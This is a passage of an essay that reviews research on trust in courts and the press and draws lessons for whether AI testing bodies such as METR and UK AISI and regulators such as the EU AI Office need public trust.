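Loyalty to a court matters mainly because it might make people accept a decision they oppose. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005) tested this with a survey experiment in *Why Do People Accept Public Policies They Oppose?* Their results supported the theory that a legitimate court can lead people to accept an unwelcome policy. Other studies suggest that this effect is weaker when people think a ruling is based on party politics instead of law.

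A later online experiment shows the strength and limits of the effect. American-born adults chose which of three issues mattered most to them: warrantless government monitoring of internet searches, sales tax on online purchases, or automatic citizenship for children born in the country to foreigners. They gave their opinion on the issue, then read that the Supreme Court had ruled against their view.

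Most of them did not accept the ruling. About three-quarters would support a constitutional amendment to overturn it, and about two-thirds thought people should try to get it changed. But those who were more loyal to the court at the start of the survey were more accepting, with a correlation of 0.42. That is fairly strong for an opinion survey, though it leaves more than 80% of the variation in acceptance unexplained. The correlation doesn't prove that loyalty caused acceptance, because the researchers couldn't assign loyalty at random. People who are deferential by nature might score highly on both.

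The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either pictures of a gavel, the Supreme Court building and the nine justices in their robes, or abstract shapes. On average, the court pictures made no difference to whether people accepted the ruling. But among the two-thirds of participants who seldom came across news about the court, the pictures strengthened the link between loyalty to the court and acceptance by about half. Loyal participants became more accepting of the ruling, and those with little loyalty became less accepting. The pictures seem to have reminded people of what they already thought about the court.

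A court may also use up its legitimacy by relying on it. *The Costs of Policy Legitimation* (2023) describes Jeffery Mondak's 1992 hypothesis that legitimacy works like political capital. Under this hypothesis, a court can make an unpopular policy more acceptable, but it loses some of its own standing by doing so and has less to draw on next time.

### Fair procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler offers a different explanation of why people accept decisions they dislike. He argues that they care about how an authority reached its decision as well as whether they won. A procedure seems fair to people when they can put their case before the decision is made (voice) and the authority applies the same rules to everyone and goes by the facts (neutrality). They also want the authority to treat them with dignity (respect) and to sincerely try to do what is right for those affected (trustworthy motives).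 A driver who contests a speeding fine might accept losing if the magistrate listens, explains the rule and is polite. The same driver might feel resentful even after winning if the magistrate is rude.

Tyler based this account partly on interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts, which he reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Most people never deal with the Supreme Court, so it's less obvious that they care about its procedures. In 1989 Gibson analysed a survey on whether people would accept a Supreme Court ruling that an unpopular political group had the right to demonstrate. He concluded that people's views of the court's procedures had no influence on whether they would accept the ruling.

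Tyler and Rasinski reanalysed the same data in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*. Their model allowed for an indirect effect, in which people who think the procedure is fair see the court as more legitimate and accept its ruling for that reason. Gibson's conclusion did not hold in this analysis. Gibson answered that the causation could run the other way, since people who already think the court is legitimate may assume that its procedures are fair. A single survey can't show which way the causation runs.

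Outcomes pose a similar problem, because people tend to call a procedure fair when they win, just as the readers in the British inquiry experiment judged the inquiry by its verdict. To separate procedure from outcome, researchers have to vary both. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) did this in many experiments for *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. Fair procedures made people more likely to accept a decision, but whether they liked the outcome had by far the strongest influence.

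Davis and Hitt found something similar in an experiment on support for the rule of law. The effect of that support on people's acceptance of court decisions that made democracy harder to practise depended on whether the ruling helped their own side or the other. Fair procedure is still worth having, because it's one of the few ways an honest court can influence acceptance, since it can't change its ruling to please the loser.

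### What the Supreme Court's support rests on

Political scientists have argued for years about how far the Supreme Court's legitimacy depends on its rulings. Gibson and his co-authors long held that it rests mainly on democratic values, such as commitment to the rule of law, which people learn early and keep. Their best evidence was the public's response to *Bush v. Gore*, which in effect decided the 2000 presidential election. Although the question was extremely partisan, the ruling did little lasting damage to the public's loyalty to the Court.

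Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston challenged this view in 2013. They presented evidence that people think the court less legitimate the further they judge its rulings to be from their own ideology. They also reported an experiment in which disappointment with a single ruling lowered the court's legitimacy. Gibson and Michael Nelson replied in 2015 that legitimacy depended much less on ideology and satisfaction than these findings suggested.

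Part of the disagreement may come from how little people know about the court. Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022), in *A decade-long longitudinal survey*, found that many Americans underestimated how conservative the court had become since 2020, and that those who did were less likely to support changing the institution. Some people who seem loyal to the court may therefore not realize that they disagree with it.

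#### After Dobbs

Many more people noticed the court's June 2022 ruling in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health* that there is no constitutional right to abortion. In *Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?*, Levendusky and colleagues (2024) used 18 national surveys from two decades and eight rounds of interviews with a panel. They found little sign that Democrats and Republicans saw the court differently before the ruling, but in 2022 and 2023 the two groups clearly differed on whether they liked the court, trusted it and thought it legitimate.

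A panel interviews the same people again, so the change can't be due to a different sample. It is harder to attribute all of the change to one ruling, because the court had gained a large conservative majority two years earlier and a draft of *Dobbs* had leaked to the press seven weeks before the decision. But the timing fits much better with people reacting to rulings than with loyalty based on values learned in childhood.

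Gibson's own research supported this. According to his university, WashU, he surveyed Americans in July 2022 and concluded that *Dobbs*, unlike earlier controversies, had put the court's legitimacy at risk. The damage doesn't seem to have spread to every court that rules on abortion, however. *Devolving Dobbs* (2025) studied the high courts of American states, which now decide many abortion cases, and found changes in specific support but not in diffuse support.

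Davis and Hitt reconcile these results most convincingly. In their view, a single unwelcome ruling causes irritation that fades, but years of rulings for the same side turn irritation into lasting dissatisfaction, which wears away loyalty. For decades after the civil rights era, the court's rulings gave neither party a consistent advantage. Its present majority leans heavily one way, and Davis and Hitt's surveys show that diffuse support is consistently higher among Republicans than among Democrats. They still expect the remaining loyalty to prevent major reforms.

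#### The readings from 2026

Approval of the court has since fallen further. In Gallup's July 2026 poll, 33% approved, the lowest share in the 26 years of the series, and 61% disapproved.

| Approve of the Supreme Court's work | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July 2025 | 39% | 75% | 11% |
| Gallup, July 2026 | 33% | 58% | 12% |
| Marquette Law School, July 2026 | 47% | 74% | 22% |

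The two pollsters' figures for the same month differ by 14 points, so the changes within each series are more informative than the levels. Marquette's figure fell to 43% in September, according to Conway (2026) in *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*. In *Record Party Gaps in Job Approval of Supreme Court, Congress*, Jones and Hogenboom-Jones reported a record 64-point gap between the parties in Gallup's July 2025 poll. A year later, the gap had shrunk to 46 points.

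It shrank because Republicans became unhappy. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court public approval rating hits all-time low* recounts that the court had struck down President Trump's global tariffs and blocked his attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. Democrats presumably welcomed both rulings but barely changed their opinion of the court. This is the reverse of what Gibson and colleagues found in 1998, since displeasing rulings hurt the court's standing more than pleasing ones helped it. Democrats had other reasons for discontent, though, including rulings that expanded the president's power to dismiss officials.

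Approval is also a poor guide to what people think of individual rulings. The Spokesman-Review reports that Marquette asked about 13 recent decisions and found majority support for 11, although 58% of people thought the court based its decisions mainly on politics. Among Republicans, 63% wrongly believed that the court rarely or never sided with Trump.

*Don't Judge the Supreme Court by Its Polls*, an opinion piece in the conservative magazine City Journal, argues that low approval doesn't mean lost legitimacy. This is correct, because approval measures specific support, but Levendusky and colleagues asked about legitimacy separately and found that it had polarised too. The 2026 approval polls can't show whether Republicans have now lost some loyalty to the Court as well.

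### Independent courts and public confidence

In *Confidence in the Judiciary*, Marc Bühlmann and Ruth Kunz (2011) compared countries and linked more independent judicial systems with greater public confidence. This suggests that independence increases confidence, but countries with independent courts also tend to be richer and less corrupt, and such comparisons can't easily separate these effects.

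Each year the European Commission publishes the EU Justice Scoreboard, which includes a survey on how independent people think their country's courts and judges are. In the latest edition, published on 4 June 2026, perceived independence had improved or stayed stable since 2016 in 20 of the 27 member states (European Commission, 2026). Compared with the year before, it had improved or stayed stable in 17 and fallen in nine. Combining "improved" and "stable" may make the trend look better than it is, because countries where confidence stayed low are grouped with those where it rose.

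People who doubt their courts' independence most often blame interference or pressure from government and politicians, followed by pressure from economic interests, according to the legal journal eucrim. The balance varies by country. For Bulgaria, which fell to last place in 2026, 4liberty.eu lists pressure from economic or other special interests first among the reasons given, ahead of political pressure. In Greece, 57% said that courts and judges are not independent, and nearly half of respondents said that politicians interfere in court decisions, according to Millet News' *Majority in Greece do not believe judiciary is independent, EU justice scoreboard finds*.

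Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz (2025) report that, in the 2025 survey, more than three-quarters of people who think well of their courts said that the status and position of judges help to guarantee independence. In every member state, at least half of them cited a lack of government pressure. These answers are weak evidence that formal protection for judges creates trust. Respondents were reacting to reasons the survey suggested, and people who already trust the courts will tend to agree with any flattering explanation. Probably few of them could describe how their country appoints or dismisses a judge.

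These answers do show that people across the EU who doubt a judge worry more about politicians than about business. Suspicions about AI testers may differ, because the companies they test are among the richest in the world and testers depend on those companies for access to the evidence, while judges don't usually depend on litigants for it.

### What carries over to AI oversight

The research on loyalty is discouraging for new bodies. UK AISI dates from 2023, and few people are likely to have formed any attachment to it. If Gibson and colleagues are right about older courts, public approval of an AI tester won't quickly turn into loyalty that lasts when it reports unwelcome findings. Courts also hear many kinds of case, so their rulings can satisfy different groups in turn. An AI tester works on one subject, so if advanced AI is dangerous, an honest tester will keep disappointing the same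 people and can't alternate good and bad news for balance.

Publicity may not help much either. The surveys in Poland and Hungary suggest that people who learn more about a politically controlled body become more aware of that control. Americans who read about CAISSI for the first time would learn that the White House pushed out one of its directors after four days and reportedly told it to stop publishing assessments. In the experiment with the gavel and robes, symbols of authority also made people with little loyalty more resistant. AI testers have no comparable symbols, and a grander building or an official seal would probably do little for a body people hadn't heard of.

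A little-known body might instead benefit from the public's loyalty to a better-known one. In an experiment in Germany, researchers found evidence that the country's Constitutional Court could increase public support for rulings of the EU's Court of Justice by applying them. A national academy of sciences or a respected medical body might similarly help an AI tester by checking and endorsing its report. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would work only with people who trust the endorser.

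Tyler's account fits AI developers better than it fits the public. When METR or UK AISI examines a model, the public sees no hearing and isn't a party to the case, so people have little opportunity to judge whether the tester listened to them or treated them with respect. They can still judge its neutrality and motives. The developer's position is more like a litigant's. A tester that lets a company comment on a draft may get cooperation more easily, but the public could see this as a sign of capture. Publishing the company's comments with the tester's replies would let readers judge whether the company got more than a chance to be heard.

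The most important difference is that courts settle disputes, while testers mostly state facts. A citizen can think that the Supreme Court got *Dobbs* wrong and still accept that it had the right to decide. She can't believe a finding that a model is dangerous while thinking it false. The experiments on courts measured whether people would go along with a decision or try to overturn it, so they bear on whether people defer to a finding or comply with it, and hardly at all on whether they believe it. (Courts make findings of fact too, such as whether a defendant was at the scene, but these studies were about disputed policies.)

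Regulators have more in common with courts. If the EU's AI Office orders a company to withdraw a popular model, millions of users will lose something they value, and many will think the order is wrong. The Office will then need them to accept its right to decide, just as a court does. The British regulator that the Commons committee wants would be in the same position. Either could hold a public hearing before a ban, where the developer, its critics and some users could speak. Researchers could ask people what they thought of the hearing, once before the regulator announced its decision and again afterwards.

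## What research on the press shows

Like an AI tester, a newspaper tells people things they can't check for themselves, and it can't make anyone act on them. Trust in the press is therefore a better guide than trust in the courts to whether people will believe a finding. The public also hears about AI testers mostly through the press, so distrust of the press may affect the testers directly.

### Fifty years of falling trust

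Gallup asks Americans how much they trust mass media, such as newspapers, TV and radio, to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. It first asked in 1972, according to Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*. In the 1970s, between 68% and 72% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust. That share was 53% at the next reading, in 1997. It dropped to 44% in 2004 and has never returned to a majority. The lowest reading was 28%, in September 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.*

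Overall trust in the media rose from 28% in 2025 to 33% in 2026. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that trust rose from 8% to 22% among Republicans and slipped from 51% to 50% among Democrats. The 2025 poll had a margin of error of four points, according to Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low*. If the 2026 poll had a similar margin, chance alone could explain the five-point overall rise, but probably not the 14-point rise among Republicans.

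The best international figures come from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, which surveys almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories each year. In 2026, 37% agreed that they could trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the series began in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 places, according to a University of Oxford summary. The sharpest fall was in the Philippines, from 38% to 28%. Chua (2026) connects this fall with deep political divisions, sustained attacks on the media and a shift towards social media and AI tools.

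People can also answer that they neither agree nor disagree, so a figure of 37% doesn't mean that the other 63% distrust the news. In the institute's surveys from 2015 to 2023, the average answer was slightly on the trusting side of neutral.

Other polls from 2026 give very different impressions of how much Americans trust the press. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) reports a survey from the same month as Gallup's that found almost double the level of trust. Radcliffe and Burton (2026), in *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks*, describe an AP-NORC and USAFacts poll that found a lower level.

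| Poll | What people rated | Answers that count as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, September 2026 | Information from local news organisations | A lot, some | 75% |
| Pew, September 2026 | Information from national news organisations | A lot, some | 62% |
| Gallup, September 2026 | Mass media reporting news fully, accurately and fairly | A great deal, a fair amount | 33% |
| AP-NORC and USAFacts, July–August 2026 | National TV news as a source of information | A great deal, quite a bit | 22% |

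Gallup's question sets a high standard, since someone who finds the news accurate but incomplete might reasonably say no. AP-NORC counts only fairly strong trust. Responses also depend on the term used. In a YouGov survey from May 2026, as many Americans viewed "news media" unfavourably as favourably, but favourable views of "journalism" exceeded unfavourable ones by 23 points, according to Radio Ink's *Radio Beats Podcasts, Print, and AI for Monthly News Reach* (2026).

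Americans also value the work of the press more than these figures suggest. Pew Research Center's *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check* (2026) found that 80% think criticism from news organisations stops political leaders from doing things they shouldn't. Far more people want this scrutiny than trust the news organisations that provide it, and the same is true of AI oversight and the bodies responsible for it.

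### "The media" and a person's own outlet

People often rate "the media" lower than the outlet they use themselves. Pew Research Center's *Americans' trust in local and national news organizations increases* describes a 2025 survey in which 57% of Republicans and Republican-leaning people regularly got news from Fox News. That September, only 8% of Republicans told Gallup that they trusted the mass media. Even if all of that 8% watched Fox News, around half of Republicans regularly used a major news outlet while expressing little or no trust in the media.

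One reason is that people choose their own outlet, but "the media" also includes all the outlets they have rejected. Some may not count their own outlet as part of "the media". A conservative who hears "the mass media" may think of CNN and the *New York Times*, while a liberal may think of Fox News, so they give low ratings to different outlets.

People can use an outlet without trusting it, though. In a CNN survey from May 2026, 55% of Americans said there was nobody they trusted to tell them about politics, according to Mediaite's *New CNN Poll*. Only 5% named Fox News. That question was demanding too, because respondents had to name one specific person or source, and someone who half-trusts four newspapers might well answer "nobody".

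A poll about "AI regulators" has the same problem. One person may think of a careful scientist and another of a senator who doesn't understand technology, so the poll could make a competent office look worse than a poll that named the office would.

Readers who dislike a newspaper can switch to another, so those who remain mostly trust it. This is another advantage that AI overseers lack, because people can't choose which country's AI regulator covers the products they use.

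### Trust in the press and trust in politics

Hanitzsch, Van Dalen and Steindl (2018), in *Caught in the Nexus*, compared confidence in the press across countries and over time, using the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They had data from 2010–2014 and at least one earlier period for 45 countries. Confidence had fallen in 24 of them and risen in 14, so the decline Americans talk about is far from universal. Japan had the largest rise, from 53% in the early 1980s to 74%.

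They then used answers from more than 62,000 people in 52 countries to look for what distinguished people who trusted the press from people who didn't. Trust in parliament, government and political parties had by far the strongest link. People one standard deviation higher in political trust (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread) were about 0.4 of a standard deviation higher in trust in the press. Reading newspapers, education and trusting other people all had much weaker links. Where political trust had fallen since the previous survey, trust in the press had usually fallen too, with a correlation of 0.61.

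Hanitzsch and colleagues call the link between trust in the press and trust in politicians the "trust nexus", and found it stronger in politically polarised societies. They suspect that anti-elite feeling drives it, because people who think a corrupt elite runs the country may count journalists as part of it. But each survey used a new sample, so the researchers can't tell whether distrust of politicians spreads to the press, critical reporting damages trust in politicians, or something else lowers both. The survey format may also exaggerate the link, because interviewers read out a list of organisations and ask for confidence in each, and some people will give much the same answer to all of them.

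The United States had a particularly strong link between political and press trust for a Western democracy, and the largest fall in confidence in the press, from 55.9% in 1990 to 22.8% in 2011. Hanitzsch and colleagues suggest that two-party systems are more vulnerable to polarisation, and that cynical American political reporting has also reduced trust in journalists. They cite earlier researchers who blamed the fall partly on the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal. The scandal can't explain most of the fall, because confidence had already halved by the 1995 survey, three years before the scandal broke.

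Polarisation doesn't fully explain the American case either. Across countries, people in more polarised societies did not trust the press less once the researchers accounted for other differences. Polarisation only strengthened the link between trust in the press and political trust. The size of the American drop between 1990 and 1995 is also odd, because 53% of Americans still trusted the media in Gallup's 1997 poll. Some of the drop could be due to a change in how the survey that recorded it selected or interviewed people.

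Because of the trust nexus, an AI tester's reputation may depend partly on politicians it has no control over. A scandal in the British cabinet could lower trust in UK AISI even if its scientists made no mistakes. Some evidence suggests that independence would help. Hanitzsch and colleagues cite Ariely's study of 32 European countries, which found a weaker link between trust in the media and trust in politics where the media had more autonomy and journalists were more professional. People in those countries seem to judge the press more on its own record, although the countries differ in many other ways.

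### Changing news habits

Politics is only one possible explanation for the decline. In *The link between changing news use and trust*, Fletcher, Andı and colleagues examined whether the decline is related to how people get their news. They used 667,001 answers from the Reuters Institute's surveys in 46 countries between 2015 and 2023. Overall, trust fell by only about 0.08 on a five-point scale. It fell in 24 countries, rose in 13 and showed no clear trend in the other nine.

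People who watched television news trusted the news more in 89% of the national surveys. Social media users trusted it slightly less on average, though most of the surveys showed no clear difference. Within countries, trust tended to fall as fewer people watched television news and more got their news from social media, even after the researchers adjusted for political polarisation, press freedom and people's own news habits.

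These effects are small. Between 2015 and 2023, the share of Americans who watched television news each week fell from 64% to 48%, and the share who got news from social media rose from 40% to 48%. By Fletcher and colleagues' estimates, a shift of that size is associated with a drop in trust of about 0.17 points on the five-point scale.

Fletcher and colleagues suggest several explanations. Television lets viewers see events for themselves, and many broadcasters try to be impartial. On social media, a news story may appear beside rumours and beneath comments that mock it. But they accept that the causation could run the other way, since people who stop trusting the evening news may stop watching it. They surveyed different people each year, so their data can't show which change came first. To find out, a researcher would need to follow the same people over time, or pay a randomly chosen group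 to change their news habits for a few months.

### Why both sides see bias

A viewer may watch a whole broadcast and still be convinced that it was slanted. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 144 Stanford students American television coverage of the September 1982 massacre in Beirut, in which a Lebanese Christian militia allied with Israel killed large numbers of Palestinian refugees and other civilians in the Sabra and Shatila camps. People disagreed bitterly about how much responsibility Israel bore. Some of the students supported Israel, some supported the Arab side, and others were neutral or had mixed views.

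All the students watched the same clips. The pro-Arab students thought that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while the pro-Israeli students thought that 16% were favourable and 57% unfavourable. Each group believed the coverage favoured the other side and would turn neutral viewers against its own. The neutral students' judgements fell in between.

Vallone, Ross and Lepper thought that a broadcast giving both sides equal treatment looks unfair to people who are sure one side is right. They also suggested that the groups noticed and remembered different things. Among supporters of each side, those who knew more about the subject saw more bias.

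In the experiment on British inquiries, readers judged a report by its verdict. This finding goes further, because these broadcasts gave no verdict and both groups still thought the coverage went against them.

AI testers often publish mixed reports that invite the same reaction. Suppose a tester finds that a new model can plan a break-in on a company network, but that its safeguards stop most attempts to misuse it. The developer's engineers may complain that a laboratory exercise exaggerates the danger, while campaigners may call the report a whitewash because some attempts got through. Judging by the evidence from Stanford, both groups may see more bias than an ordinary reader would because they know a lot about AI. Journalists are also likely to ask them for comment.

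Criticism from both developers and campaigners doesn't show that a tester is doing something right, because a careless report can also annoy everyone. If both groups complain about almost everything a tester publishes, good or bad, their complaints are no evidence either way about the quality of its work.

Specific complaints are more useful than general accusations that METR is too soft or too alarmist, which give readers nothing to check. The commenter who objected to OpenAI's conditions for METR's investigation pointed to restrictions that METR had disclosed, so anyone could check them and decide whether they mattered. A tester could also show a draft to a panel of people with no stake in the dispute and ask whether it seems slanted, though few neutral people know enough to notice a technical omission.

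### What people learn when they distrust the news

In *Why Americans Hate the Media and How It Matters* (2012), the political scientist Jonathan Ladd found that people who distrust the press learn less from it about changing national conditions, such as the state of the economy, and rely more on their party loyalties. In an earlier paper on the 2004 presidential election, he found that party loyalty also had more influence on the votes of people who distrusted the press.

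Suppose unemployment falls under a Democratic president. A Republican who trusts the news may reluctantly accept that the economy has improved. One who distrusts the news may still believe the economy is getting worse, because he expects that under a Democrat.

It is harder to show that distrust *causes* this. Ladd couldn't assign distrust of the press at random in his surveys. Strong partisans may reject unwelcome news and resent the people who report it, in which case party loyalty explains both the distrust and the failure to learn. Researchers can compare people with equally strong loyalties, but survey questions measure loyalty imperfectly. Researchers can also measure trust before conditions change, which rules out the latest news as the source of the distrust, but some lasting trait could still cause both the distrust and the failure to learn. Distrustful people may also fail to learn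 because they follow different outlets and never see the information.

Distrust probably has some effect, because experiments that assigned sources at random, like the one with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, changed what people believed. But Ladd's surveys can't establish how large the effect is outside the laboratory. A better test would show a randomly chosen group a politician's attack on the press, which Ladd has found can lower trust in it, and then measure how much they learned from a week of ordinary news.

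If Ladd is right, distrustful people will also rely on party loyalty when they hear about AI findings. That loyalty would give them little guidance at present, because Democrats and Republicans agree closely on whether developers should face independent tests. This could change if one party sides with developers or a president attacks a particular tester. People who distrust the news might then divide by party over whether a model is dangerous, while people who trust the news still respond to the evidence.

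### Explanations and corrections in the newsroom

Newsrooms have tried to win back trust by being more open, and the results have been as mixed as those for governments. In *You Ain't Seen Nothing Yet* (2014), Michael Karlsson, Christer Clerwall and Lars Nord tested news articles with various kinds of openness on 1,320 people in Sweden. They found almost no effect on how credible people found the articles or their source.

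In *The Story Behind the Story*, Gina Masullo and colleagues had more success with a more visible approach, a box next to a news story that explained how and why the journalists had reported it. Readers who saw the box beside stories from *USA Today* and *The Tennessean* thought somewhat better of the newspaper. However, these experiments measured first impressions, and readers may stop noticing a box that appears beside every story.

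In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Jessica Freitag, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that when a news outlet corrected a false report, people's beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the outlet fell. This seems to contradict the experiments on scientists, in which admitting a mistake helped the scientist's reputation.

The results may differ because the researchers made different comparisons. Without the correction, readers of the false news report had no reason to think the outlet had made a mistake, so the correction revealed an error as well as suggesting that the outlet was honest. In the experiment with the science blogger, all readers learned about the flaw, and the only difference was whether he or somebody else pointed it out.

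An AI tester that corrects an error may therefore lose some trust compared with one whose error never becomes public. But if outsiders are likely to find the error anyway, the tester is better off announcing it first. METR publishes code and data behind its time horizons, so an outsider could have found the mistake in its curves. A tester that publishes nothing is under less pressure to admit mistakes, and readers can learn little from its silence about how many it makes.

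### The press as carrier

For most people, believing an AI finding means trusting both the organisation that did the test and the one that reported it. Distrust of the reporter can weaken belief in the finding as much as distrust of the tester. In the worked example, a warning from a trusted tester raised the first reader's estimate of the danger from 20% to about 69%. If she reads that warning in a newspaper, and thinks there is a 50% chance the paper would print a warning whatever the tester found, her estimate should rise only to about 30%.

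Sceptics have reasons to doubt the press besides a general dislike of journalists. In a June 2026 survey cited by Pew Research Center, a large majority of Americans thought that both corporate and political interests influence the country's news organisations at least somewhat. Some news organisations' ties to AI companies are public. The Associated Press, which broke much of the news about CAISSI, made a deal with Anthropic for election coverage, and the *New York Times* is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. A sceptic could suspect the AP of going easy on a business partner and the *Times* of attacking an opponent, even if both keep their lawyers out of their reporting.

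How a finding reaches people can also affect whether they believe it. Fletcher and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to trust the same story less when they reached it through Facebook, and other research showing that people who get news on social media find it harder to remember which organisation published it. Someone who can't recall whether a story came from a newspaper or a stranger is unlikely to remember that a finding came from METR, so their trust in METR won't help them believe it.

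According to Press Gazette, the share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in 2026 and reached 16% among those under 35. About a fifth of people worldwide trust chatbots' answers, and only 6% do in Britain. Getting news from chatbots adds a complication peculiar to AI, because someone who asks ChatGPT what METR found out about OpenAI is relying on a product of the company METR investigated, even if the answer is accurate.

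No well-known study has measured how much distrust of the press reduces belief in AI findings, but *Trust in the European Union* (Brosius, van Elsas and de Vreese, 2019) examined how the amount and tone of news coverage affected trust in the EU. It combined an analysis of the coverage with surveys from ten countries between 2004 and 2015. Researchers could use the same method to study trust in UK AISI, if enough people come to recognise its name.

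An experiment could give a clearer answer sooner. Researchers would ask people how much they trust UK AISI and several news outlets, then show everyone the same finding, randomly presented as the institute's own web page, a story in an outlet they trust, or a story in one they distrust. If people who trust the institute reject its finding when it appears in an outlet they distrust, better testing won't persuade them. The institute would need other ways to reach them, perhaps through local news, which three-quarters of Americans say they trust at least somewhat.

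## Whether oversight of AI needs public trust

Better ways of getting findings to the public are worth the effort only if oversight depends on what the public believes. Many people who write about AI assume that it does. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023), for example, calls trust essential to governing a new technology that affects citizens' lives. Spelled out in full, the usual argument has four steps:

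1. The public cannot check what oversight bodies find.
2. People therefore accept a finding only if they trust the body that produced it.
3. A finding that people don't accept doesn't change what developers or governments do.
4. Oversight bodies must therefore win the public's trust.

The claim that the public can't check findings is mostly true, although events or outside critics sometimes expose a tester's mistakes. The other steps in the argument are weaker.

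### Accepting a finding without trusting its source

People often decide whether to believe a finding without considering the tester's merits. They may judge it by its conclusion, as readers of the invented British inquiry did, or by party loyalty. Stoker, Jennings and Norris, in *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?*, cite a 2019 poll in which three-quarters of Republicans called President Trump honest and trustworthy. By then the *Washington Post* had counted more than 12,000 false or misleading claims by him. If party loyalty can outweigh that many claims, a good record may not help a tester much once a party leader attacks it.

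People can also judge by whether several experts agree, even if they don't fully trust any of them. In the worked example, a reader who thought a tester was 50% likely to be captured lowered her estimate of danger from 20% to 13% after a reassuring report. Suppose two more testers she suspects equally also find the system safe. Each report multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.58, so all three lower her estimate to about 5%. A single report from a tester she trusted completely would have lowered it to 3%.

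This works only if the testers' faults are unrelated. If one developer controls access for all three and has captured either all of them or none, her estimate stays at about 13%, the same as after reading one report.

### Findings that work without the public

Suppose the EU's AI Office and METR both conclude that the same model is unsafe, and the public ignores them. The AI Office can still order the developer to withdraw the model, and can fine it if it refuses, by up to €600 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. The developer could challenge the decision in court, but the judges would rule on the law and the evidence, whether or not the public trusted the Office.

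METR can only publish its finding, so somebody else has to act on it, but that doesn't have to be the public. An insurer could refuse to cover a hospital that uses the model, or an investor could demand a fix before investing more. If the model later caused harm, the victims could use METR's report in court as evidence that the developer had known of the danger. Underwriters and judges would have to find METR credible, but this could work even if the average voter had never heard of it.

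Developers also act on some findings before the public knows about them. UK AISI reports vulnerabilities to companies before they release a model, and the companies can fix these without anyone outside noticing.

In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill described two ways accountability can work. It can punish bad conduct, which gives institutions a reason to behave well, and it can give outsiders evidence about whom to trust. A fine hurts a company even if nobody trusts the regulator, but parents will take their children out of a school because of a bad inspection report only if they believe the report.

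Public belief matters most when people have to act on a finding themselves. If a developer lets anyone download a model, no regulator can recall every copy, so a later warning works only if users believe it. Believing a reassurance can matter just as much. O'Neill gives the example of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which some parents refused because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than measles. Their children were left at risk because the parents didn't believe assurances that the vaccine was safe.

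### Laws and budgets

The polls found that voters can want a body to oversee AI without trusting the ones that might do it. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that as AI becomes an issue in mass politics, public preferences increasingly affect which rules politicians can credibly pursue. Fear of AI might therefore be enough to get an oversight law passed, even if few people trust the body that will enforce it.

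Defenders of the four-step argument can reply that even after a law passes, an oversight body needs money every year and protection from politicians who dislike its findings. Public support for oversight in general doesn't guarantee either. Large majorities of Americans wanted independent tests of AI in 2026, but that didn't protect CAISI from the White House. Support can also fade. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion on AI rules to change as people experience the technology, and compare it with opinion on nuclear power, which has been very sensitive to dramatic events.

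Oversight needs lasting political support, but trust in a particular body doesn't always provide it. Most Americans trusted the CDC on vaccines when Kennedy dismissed its advisers. The US Supreme Court is a better example for those who argue that oversight needs public trust, since Davis and Hitt expect the public's remaining loyalty to protect it from major reforms. But the Court also has more than two centuries of history and judges with life tenure. A new AI tester would probably benefit more from a fixed term for its director, a secure budget and a few determined allies in each party than from a good poll rating, though public trust could help it get them.

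The political theorist Mark Warren argues that democracy can't work without some trust, even though elections, free speech and the separation of powers limit how much harm people can do when others trust them.

### Deserving trust

O'Neill objects to the aim of winning trust. Other people decide whether to trust an institution, so it can only try to deserve their trust and provide evidence that it does. She thinks an audit that leads people to trust the untrustworthy is worse than useless. She also warns against using polls to decide whom to trust, because large numbers of people can be wrong, even if advertisers claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls the aim of having more trust misconceived.

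Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, similarly criticise efforts to raise trust in the AI systems that governments use. They warn of "manufactured trust", which rises regardless of how well a system performs, and argue that some scepticism helps keep AI fair and accountable. A body that tests AI could also manufacture trust, for example by spending money on a friendly spokesperson instead of on better tests.

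The political scientist Pippa Norris argues that trust in a body is good only when it matches the body's performance. That gives four cases, since people may or may not trust a body, and it may or may not deserve their trust.

| | The body deserves trust | The body doesn't deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Warranted trust: believing a pollution reading from one of Gujarat's randomly assigned auditors | Misplaced trust: buying a mortgage security in 2006 because of its top credit rating |
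| **People distrust it** | Misplaced distrust: rejecting all of the IPCC's conclusions because of one mistake about glaciers | Warranted distrust: doubting a clean reading from an auditor whom a Gujarat factory chose and paid |

A campaign to raise public trust in an oversight body helps only if the distrust is misplaced. If the distrust is warranted, the campaign makes things worse unless the body also improves.

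Norris thinks people underestimate the danger of misplaced trust, according to *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), a summary of her lecture by the World Association for Public Opinion Research. In *Trust in Government Redux* (2022), she tested how well trust matches performance by comparing survey answers from around 80 societies with experts' ratings of how well each was governed. People trusted better governments more in societies with free media, but she found no such relationship where the state controlled information. The match was also weaker in less educated societies.

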